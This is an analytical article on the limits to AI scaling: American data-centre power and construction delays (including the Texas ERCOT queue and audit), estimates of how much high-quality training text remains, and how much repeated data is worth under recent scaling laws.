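Analysts use electricity companies' demand forecasts to judge how fast supply can grow. When Epoch AI did this in 2024, the utility Dominion was planning for data-centre growth of 10 to 15% a year in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the country, and a neighbouring utility expected 17%. Epoch AI chose 15% for the whole country, which would take American data centres from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. It assumed that ordinary computing would need 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI, and that one developer might gather 8 GW of that for a single run. Because each step was uncertain, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW for the single run.

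Construction has since moved faster than the central forecast. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), the United States had 65 GW of data centres operating in November 2026 and another 58 GW under construction. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, may measure capacity slightly differently from Epoch AI. But even if developers finished only half of what they are now building, the total would pass 90 GW, probably well before 2030.

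Forecasters disagree even about how much electricity data centres use today. In a forecast that Epoch AI cited in 2024, Goldman Sachs expected American data centres to use 400 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts demand at 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030. Both forecasts imply growth of about 15% a year, so almost all of the difference comes from the starting level. An analyst who combines one forecaster's growth rate with another's starting level could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

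Equipment orders help show whether a site can open on its planned date. A site on the grid needs transformers, which reduce the voltage of incoming power, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives lead times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. Introl is a vendor in this market, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are right, a transformer ordered in December 2026 will arrive between May and September 2029. A site due to open in 2028 with no transformer on order will probably be late, unless its developer can buy one that somebody else has ordered.

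Gas turbines, which many developers want for generating power on site, also have waits of several years. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) cites permit filings for a campus in New Mexico. The applicant planned to install 34 turbines from two manufacturers, in a mix "depending on availability for purchase", so it had evidently not secured them.

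### Why the Texas queue is so long

A data centre that wants grid power has to apply to the grid operator, which studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load. Adding up the waiting applications gives a very high estimate of future demand. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that the queue of large users at the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), grew from about 410 GW in April 2026 to 438 GW in June. It reached 474 GW in August.

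The Texas grid has never supplied close to that much power. Its record peak, set on 22 July, was 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. About 90% of the requested power was for data centres, which is more than thirty times the 13.5 GW that S&P Global (2026) forecasts Texan data centres will draw from the grid in 2026.

Many of these requests are speculative. Knuhtsen and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis describe landowners and new developers announcing projects based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, grid studies or equipment orders. Other requests are duplicates, like the double orders for memory. A developer that needs one 500 MW site can apply at three locations, which adds 1,500 MW to the queue.

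Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, makes such requests more expensive. Applicants must prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept disconnection in an emergency. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*), but the rule does not require them to disclose a request for the same project in another state, such as Ohio. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the law slowed speculative filings, but the queue still grew by 64 GW between April and August.

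Estimates of the real demand vary widely. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of the April queue as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 100 GW. In September, ERCOT sorted projects for its first group study, Batch Zero. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT conditionally placed 66 GW in the top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW. Some excluded projects may be genuine but not yet ready. The top tier alone is almost five times S&P Global's forecast of demand for 2026, though its projects would connect over several years.

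Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue on 3 August. In response, ERCOT suspended Batch Zero and stopped approving data centres of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. Texas had previously asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. When the audit required projects to answer before they could connect, 93% of 465 projects replied to ERCOT, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

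On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Texas resumed issuing them on 16 November, and some reports said the freeze was over. But a permit to build doesn't give a project a grid connection, and National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. Abbott has lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

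The pause therefore delays serious projects as well as speculative ones, for an unknown length of time. It also makes forecasting harder. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT officials warned the pause could affect their next long-term load forecast. The pause exempts data centres that generate all their own power and those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid.

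### Watching building sites from space

Satellite images show which projects are being built, whatever their developers have announced. Cleanview examines new images every month and records a start when the foundation and steel go up, not when land is cleared. By this measure, developers started 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 GW in the third, a fall of 28%. They started another 4.6 GW in October alone.

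A few very large buildings can swing a quarterly total. Three of them, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, made up over a third of October's total. If developers had started those three a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14%. But timing explains only part of the slowdown, because the number of buildings started also fell, from 96 to 65.

Images can also show how close a building is to opening. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed a New Jersey campus that the developer DataOne was building for Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing. DataOne had promised 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In September, an executive said the first 50 MW building was almost ready, but the images showed chillers, the machines that cool the water, for only half of it. Workers were still installing the rest in mid-December, so about 25 MW was running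 when 100 MW was due.

DataOne put up the building's shell very quickly, then spent months installing the electrical and cooling equipment, so an analyst who had seen only the walls would have expected the building to open much sooner. Satellite images are less useful for problems that aren't visible at the site, such as a missing gas-pipeline permit. Analysts find those problems in regulators' filings.

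### A model of lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait for computing power at different levels of spending. A small developer can rent chips almost at once, but a very large one has to wait for new buildings, power stations and eventually chip factories.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
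| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI inferred from these estimates a rough rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though the same article elsewhere implies 8 months. Individual projects also vary a lot. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion campus may take four to five years.

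Epoch AI predicted that these longer waits would slow the growth of compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay this by only about two years, but Epoch AI delayed it by five, to about 2035, because it expects the delays to accumulate as investors wait to see what one cluster earns before they pay for a much larger one. The prediction covers a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

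The estimated lead times have been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI's example of a two-year build, a campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 GW in 2026. Oracle, which supplies computing from the site to OpenAI, had delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September, according to Kern. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Epoch AI puts the first six at 618 MW, so all eight would have about 820 MW. The planned 1.2 GW probably includes cooling and other overheads.

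There is little sign yet of the predicted slowdown, though 2035 is still too far off to test the prediction. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from about 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW, and worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Investors have funded new projects before earlier ones paid off. Cleanview found that developers started 38 GW of American capacity in the past twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve, while most of the earlier projects were still unfinished. This overlap lets computing capacity keep growing quickly despite long lead times, but it leaves investors with more unfinished buildings if demand disappoints.

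### How many data centres are late in 2026?

The most widely quoted estimate, from Sightline Climate (2026), is that 30 to 50% of the data centre capacity due in 2026 will not be ready that year. Sightline counted 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of these, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Early in the year, 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no progress beyond an announcement, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

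Sightline renamed itself Currence in June, as it announced in CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), published in July, reports the same figures as Currence's estimate, so it does not independently confirm Sightline's estimate.

Even if half of the 16 GW were delayed, the 8 GW that opened in 2026 would exceed the nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, which Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes as the highest yet. Delays were also common in 2025. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their opening dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

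Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the estimate is of little use for judging the projects that matter. In their view, Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, many of them from inexperienced developers whose data centres were never going to open in 2026. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Over six months, they changed their own forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for data centres that those companies and others rent.

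SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it has an interest in discrediting Sightline's. A stable forecast can also be wrong, and SemiAnalysis's figures for the end of 2026 can't be checked until then. But Cleanview's images support the claim that Sightline missed a lot of construction. They show that developers started building about 10 GW in the United States between April and September 2025. With normal building times, most of that should open in the second half of 2026 or early in 2027. Sightline found only half as much under construction for 2026 worldwide.

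Both firms can be right about the projects they follow. Half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October of that year, according to Currence figures in Bryant's column, and those will certainly be late. A large share of projects is late compared with the dates in press releases, but the share is probably much smaller compared with the schedules of experienced builders who have equipment on order.

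Leading AI developers also rely on inexperienced builders. Bryant reports that newcomers are building almost half of the American pipeline by capacity. SB Energy, which SoftBank backs, has contracts for 8.8 GW of data centres, many intended for OpenAI, but none is operating yet.

The causes of delay differ from site to site. Late deliveries set the New Jersey campus back by two months. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's newer GB200 chips delayed Core Scientific at a campus in Denton, Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that an exploding transformer disrupted the company's supplies. Local politics is a growing problem. Gerke (2026), in *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung*, cites a count of at least 47 larger American projects that were late, cancelled or blocked in 2026, and says that more than 1,000 municipalities have restricted data centres. The count does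 not include a total for comparison. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

### Is American power the limit?

Some analysts think developers will have more chips than they can power. According to Bryant, Morgan Stanley expects American data-centre developers to lack about a third of the electricity they would need through 2028 to run the chips it expects to be sold. The bank's analysts wrote that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". CTVC, whose owner Currence sells data on this problem, also calls power the bottleneck of the AI build-out and expects about half of the announced American capacity never to be built.

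The power shortfall that Morgan Stanley projects depends on its forecast of chip sales. If the memory shortage keeps manufacturers from making that many chips, developers will need less electricity and the shortfall will shrink. Evidence that power is scarce therefore doesn't show that it will run short before chips do.

Others expect developers to build their own supply. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too. Epoch AI also thought developers could add a lot of gas or solar generation within three to five years of deciding to. Many developers are trying to do this. Patrizio reports that fewer than 10% of announced projects have some or all of their generation on site, but that these make up nearly half of the announced capacity.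 Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power source, such as a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

The half of capacity with on-site power consists of announced projects, though, and these often fail. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus whose developer had not secured its turbines, shows what can go wrong. Oracle is to use the site, and the plan was to run it entirely on gas. State regulators found that its two groups of turbines could emit far more nitrogen oxides than the permits would allow. The developer switched to cleaner fuel cells in April 2026, but these also need gas, and the only pipeline planned for the site could not get permission to cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, but Oracle has told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027 and says the project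 is on track.

On-site power is therefore unlikely to be ready for a run planned for 2027 or 2028 if its developer has not already secured the turbines, permits and gas. The hypothetical run of 5e27 FLOP would need about 1.2 GW with GB200 chips, roughly the whole planned capacity of the Abilene campus. The optimists have a stronger case for 2030, because there is still time to build. But if new generation takes at least three years, a developer that wants 6 GW at the start of 2030 has to commit by the end of 2026.

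## How much high-quality text is left to train on?

Factories can make more chips, but the supply of human writing grows only as fast as people write. The best-known estimate of how much text remains comes from researchers at Epoch AI, who have published two versions under the title *Will we run out of data?* In the first, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. In the revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective data stock at about 300 trillion tokens. This is the amount of usable public text, adjusted for quality and for the option of training on the same text more than once. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

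### How much text is on the web?

The 2024 model starts with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine lists. Villalobos and colleagues inferred the size of Google's index from word counts. If a word appears on one page in every thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

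The text on web pages indexed by Google is estimated at roughly 500 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 a page. The number of pages and their average length could each be off by a factor of two or more. The page count relies on Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page. A sample of 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb, a cleaned web dataset, averaged only about 640 tokens a page. Cleaning removes menus and other clutter, so part of the 500 trillion is text not worth training on. The method could also miss a lot of text in languages other than English. English makes up about 45% of the pages in one large public crawl, but another estimate puts its share of the web at 20%, in which case the true total could be up to 2.25 times as large.

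The stock grows slowly. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. Most studies of broken links find that 2 to 16% of links stop working each year. The model projects how much people will write by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online and by a constant amount of text per user. The resulting curve fits the history of Reddit posts better than steady exponential growth does.

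### From raw text to 300 trillion tokens

Two adjustments turn the raw text into the effective stock:

effective data stock ≈ raw tokens × share good enough to use × gain from repetition

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on the same text more than once multiplies the effective stock by 2 to 5. If the web's 500 trillion raw tokens amount to 300 trillion effective ones, then between 12 and 30% of the raw tokens must be good enough to use. The web would then hold only 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique usable text, and the rest of the 300 trillion would come from repeating it.

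Their 90% range for the effective stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. This tenfold difference changes the date of exhaustion less than one might expect, because training sets have been growing so fast.

### When would training sets reach that size?

The model estimates future training set sizes by combining two projections. One extends the historical growth rate. The other starts from expected growth in training compute and assumes compute-optimal training, which means choosing the numbers of parameters and tokens that give the best model for a fixed number of training FLOP. Under that assumption, parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute.

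A simplified version of the compute projection comes close to the published result. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, training sets grow about 2.1-fold. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so a training set of 300 trillion would be 20 times as large. Growing 20-fold at that rate takes four years, which gives 2028. That is also when Villalobos and colleagues expect a compute-optimal run of 5e28 FLOP, the largest they think the stock could supply. (At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suffice for only 2.7e28 FLOP, but the difference is small next to the uncertainty in the stock.)

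At the same growth rate, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would run out about a year and a half earlier, and a stock of 1,000 trillion about a year and a half later. Uncertainty about the stock therefore accounts for about three years of the 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about how fast training sets will grow.

Once a training set matched the stock of text, a developer could still improve its models by adding parameters while holding the text fixed, which researchers call undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models by as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training would. Achieving that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow for three to six years before levelling off.

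### Why the 2022 forecast was too early

The 2022 version divided text into two stocks. The low-quality stock, which covered nearly everything people write online, was between 70 trillion and 70 quadrillion words, and developers would exhaust it between 2030 and 2050. The high-quality stock was about 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens), with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words. The researchers extended the historical trend and expected training sets to reach that size in mid-2024, with a 90% range from mid-2023 to late 2025.

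The estimate of high-quality text assumed that datasets would keep the same mix of sources. Datasets of the time took perhaps 30 to 50% of their text from books, scientific papers and code, and most of the rest from selected web pages. The researchers estimated how much of the scarcer material existed, including 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words of digitised books and 600 billion to 1 trillion words of papers. If books, papers and code came to 4 trillion words and had to make up 40% of the dataset, the dataset could not exceed 10 trillion words, however much web text was available.

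Two findings from 2023 overturned this assumption. Penedo and colleagues, who built RefinedWeb, showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Developers therefore didn't need to keep the old proportions, and the estimate of high-quality text rose fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which gave the further factor of 2 to 5. Together these factors raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. This is a little short of the published 300 trillion, presumably because the factors are rounded.

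The 2022 paper was right about how fast training sets would grow. Llama 3.1 405B was trained in 2024 on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, so the largest datasets passed the estimated high-quality stock roughly on schedule. Developers kept expanding their datasets because the estimate had left out most of the text they would learn to use. The 2024 estimate could also prove too low if filtering improves again.

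### What does "high-quality" mean in practice?

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues counted text as high-quality if people had already selected it, for example by peer-reviewing papers, correcting Wikipedia articles or upvoting links on Reddit. Developers now judge text more practically, by whether training on it improves the model.

They usually apply this standard with a classifier, a small model that scores each document by its resemblance to reference text. The Llama Team trained one to recognise pages that Wikipedia might cite. A classifier that favours these pages will probably discard useful text in other styles, such as informal explanations on forums. Other filters remove text with specific faults. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes removing web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates, partly to avoid model collapse, the deterioration that can follow when models train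 on other models' output.

Developers choose between filters by training small models on each filter's output and comparing their scores. These tests take little compute, but they can favour filters that are too strict for a large run. For example, one filter might keep the best 2% of 500 trillion tokens and another the best 20%. A small model trained on 100 billion tokens won't exhaust either set, so the stricter filter will probably score higher. A run that needs 129 trillion tokens would have to go through the stricter filter's 10 trillion about 13 times, but the looser filter's 100 trillion only about 1.3 times.

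Evidence is mixed on whether to filter text for quality or keep more of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite one experiment in which removing poor documents helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. These small gains favour volume when text is scarce. But the 2024 forecast itself relies on Penedo's finding that good filtering makes ordinary web text competitive with curated text. *RePro* (2025) notes that standard pipelines discard much of the web text they collect and treats the shortage of good text as a new bottleneck. It also proposes a method for rewriting web text, and stressing the shortage helps make the case for that method.

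### How much text does the invented run need?

The number of tokens in a run depends on how many the developer uses per parameter. Substituting this ratio into the formula for training FLOP gives:

tokens = √(training FLOP × tokens per parameter / 6)

The hypothetical run from earlier needs about 129 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, it needs 289 trillion, nearly the entire effective stock of text.

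| | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Dense, 100 tokens per parameter | Mixture-of-experts, ratio of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 129 trillion | 289 trillion | about 750 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 6.5 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Share of a 300 trillion stock | 43% | 96% | 250% |
| FLOP to process one token when serving | 13 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

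If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the bottom of the published range, all three runs need more text than exists, but 1,000 trillion tokens would be enough for each of them.

Developers often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining, because smaller models are cheaper to serve. At 100 tokens per parameter, the hypothetical run produces a model that needs about 7 trillion fewer FLOP to process each token than it would at 20. After the model has processed 700 trillion tokens for customers, the savings equal the compute used to train it. However, the model is slightly worse than one trained with the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter.

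Some small models take this much further. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), designed for devices with little memory and computing power, has 1.08 billion parameters and trained on 5.03 trillion tokens before its later training stages. That is over 4,600 tokens per parameter, more than 200 times the rule of thumb. Because the model is so small, those tokens were still only a small part of the world's text.

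Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's profits to estimate how much overtraining is profitable. The developer divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving, and customers buy more tokens when the model is better or the price is lower. If demand responds weakly to price, the most profitable ratio of training tokens to parameters stays close to 20. If demand responds more strongly to price, the ratio rises to about five times that. If demand responds strongly to both price and quality, overtraining by a factor of 100 can be profitable. The researchers assumed these responses instead of measuring them, so the results show what could be profitable but don't predict what developers will do.

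Mixture-of-experts models complicate the ratio of tokens to parameters, because a developer can count either all the parameters or only those in use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter if all are counted, almost exactly the rule of thumb, but about 670 if only those in use are. The rule comes from experiments on dense models, so it doesn't show which count to use. But since only the parameters in use add to training FLOP, a developer can train on a lot of text with a modest compute budget. By the usual formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 1e25 FLOP to train, a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B, but trained on twice as many tokens.

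At DeepSeek's ratio, the hypothetical run would need two and a half times the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. The developer would probably go ahead anyway, because it could use the same 5e27 FLOP on the available text by training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters per token instead of 1.1 trillion. That model would cost about two and a half times as much to serve, so the shortage of text would also increase the number of inference chips the developer needs.

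### Is the forecast coming true?

Several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish the size of their training sets. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal web page last updated in February 2026, lists many of these figures. The table adds DeepSeek-V4-Pro and divides the size of each training set by the model's number of parameters.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter in use | Tokens per total parameter |
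|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | about 40 trillion | 2,350 | 367 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 153 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |

One of the 2024 scenarios did not come true for these models. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use the full stock by 2025 if they overtrained their models by a factor of 100. Some developers did overtrain heavily. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, for example, received more than 1,100 tokens per parameter, about 56 times the rule of thumb. But the model was small, so its training set was about an eighth of the estimated stock. The scenario assumed that developers would overtrain their largest models to the same degree.

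The main forecast is harder to judge. If the largest training sets had grown 2.1-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 32 trillion in spring 2025 and 67 trillion in spring 2026. Llama 4 Scout exceeded that trend in April 2025, but none of the newer models in the table has a larger training set. If the largest disclosed set is still 40 trillion tokens at the end of 2026 and growth then resumes at the old rate, it will reach 300 trillion in the second half of 2029, later than the central estimate but well within the forecast's range.

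The developers with the largest fleets of AI chips, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do not publish training-set sizes for their latest models. Those sets could be considerably larger than the disclosed ones, so training sets could match the supply of high-quality text earlier than the disclosed figures suggest.

The disclosed counts also measure different things. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but the other tokenizers it tested (programs that split text into tokens) would have divided the same material into more than 15 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 on images and video as well as text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 17 trillion tokens, and the tracker lists over 8 trillion of the tokens in the dataset as synthetic. Comparing these totals with a stock of human text therefore overestimates how much of it developers have used.

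A flat total doesn't show that text is plentiful either. Developers may have stopped enlarging their training sets because they were spending more compute on reinforcement learning or because they could not find more text worth adding, and public token counts don't show which. The second explanation would mean that scarcity was already affecting their plans at a fraction of 300 trillion tokens.

### Text that developers can't freely use

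Much writing is private or requires a login to read. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. The platform figure is very rough. The researchers divided the text on each of four sites by that site's share of web traffic, and got answers from 140 trillion tokens using Reddit to 3,000 trillion using Facebook. For messaging apps, they mistakenly converted 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, when the paper's own ratio gives about 7, but this error is small for an estimate meant to be right within a factor of ten.

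Using all of this text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because it would triple the raw stock and training sets grow by about that much in the same time. Developers almost certainly can't use it all, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, rival companies control the platforms, and much of the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text.

Access to public pages has been narrowing too. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that tells automated crawlers which pages they may collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined these files and the terms of service for about 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training datasets. It found that within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had fully closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, one of those datasets, and 28% of the tokens from C4's most important, actively maintained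 sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

If the whole web followed the same pattern, losing 5% of the stock would bring the crossing forward by less than a month, and losing 45% by about ten months. These figures understate the effect of losing well-maintained sources, which publish much of the new, carefully edited text that filters are meant to find. The blocks are also incomplete, because a robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore, and developers may still hold copies of pages they collected before the restrictions.

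Developers can pay for access instead. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Reddit holds about 600 billion tokens of text, so the price is roughly $100 per million tokens a year. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens would cost $10 billion a year, as much as the high estimate for the invented run's chips. Most web text would surely be cheaper, because few sites have as much conversation or bargaining power as Reddit.

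Books can cost far more if a developer obtains them illegally. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. A trillion tokens is about 8 million books of 100,000 words, which would cost $24 billion at that price. But the settlement was compensation for piracy and did not set a price for licences. The judge in the case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, meaning that American copyright law permits it without a licence. If other courts agree, a developer could buy 8 million second-hand books at $20 each for $160 million, plus the cost of scanning them. Those books would supply less than 1% of the tokens the hypothetical run needs.

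## Can repeated, machine-written or commissioned data fill the gap?

A developer that runs short of good text can train on the same text again, have a model write more, or pay people to produce new data. Repetition is the simplest option, and researchers have measured its value most carefully.

### What is a repeated token worth?

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on datasets that they repeated to different degrees. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model went once through 178 billion tokens, and another of the same size went four times through 44 billion. The second finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.)

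That small gap in loss represents a considerable amount of data, because loss falls very slowly as data grows. The researchers' formula for fresh text predicts the same 0.5% gap for a model trained once on about 150 billion tokens. Repeating the text therefore had the same effect as losing about a sixth of the data.

To predict the value of other amounts of repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each pass over a dataset is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives approximately:

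effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and its estimated value from the experiments is 15.39. The table applies the formula to 30 trillion unique tokens, a little less than the largest training sets that developers have disclosed.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
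|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | – |
| 4 | 120 trillion | 112 trillion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 480 trillion | 317 trillion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1,200 trillion | 455 trillion | 0.36 |
| no limit | no limit | 492 trillion | approaches 0 |

The fortieth pass uses as much compute as the first but adds only about 2.5 trillion effective tokens. The figure for 40 passes is probably much too high. In the formula, repetition can stop helping but can never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs in which it did harm when they fitted the formula. They acknowledge that it badly underestimates the loss of models that failed during training, including some trained for 44 passes.

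Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, model the harm directly. They treat repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. In its simplest form the penalty is:

added loss = P × R × (parameters / U)

P is a constant fitted to the experiments. The penalty grows with model size, so a developer with a fixed amount of text should use extra compute differently. For 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the best choice under the 2023 law is a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. Under a fuller version of the new law, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity (another measure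 of prediction error) of 17.7 against 19.3.

More recent measurements also put the value of repetition lower. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text at the same model size. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

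This disagreement matters for the hypothetical run of 5e27 FLOP, which needs about 129 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 law, a developer with 30 trillion unique tokens could make up the rest by training on them for slightly under five passes. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, five passes are equivalent to 90 trillion fresh tokens, 30% less than the run needs.

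Neither result establishes what would happen at that size. The main experiments of Chai and Xiong stop at 361 million parameters, and the invented model has about 18,000 times as many. The 2023 models were larger, but still hundreds of times smaller than the invented one. A planner can count on two passes over the data and probably on three or four, but anything beyond that is risky. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens of usable text already includes a gain from repetition, so multiplying it again for repeated passes would count that gain twice.

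The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that models did much worse when they were trained on one part of the dataset several times in a row before moving to the next. Spreading the repeats across the whole run takes no extra compute.

### Can more computing make up for less text?

Several groups have studied how good a model can get when text is scarce but compute is unlimited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the models worse.

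They prevented this mainly with weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Extrapolating to models of unlimited size, they estimate that very large ensembles would do as well on 200 million tokens as the usual recipe would on about a billion, a gain of 5.17 times. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a gain of 3.75 times. The gains were similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but 30 trillion tokens is almost 20,000 times as much text.

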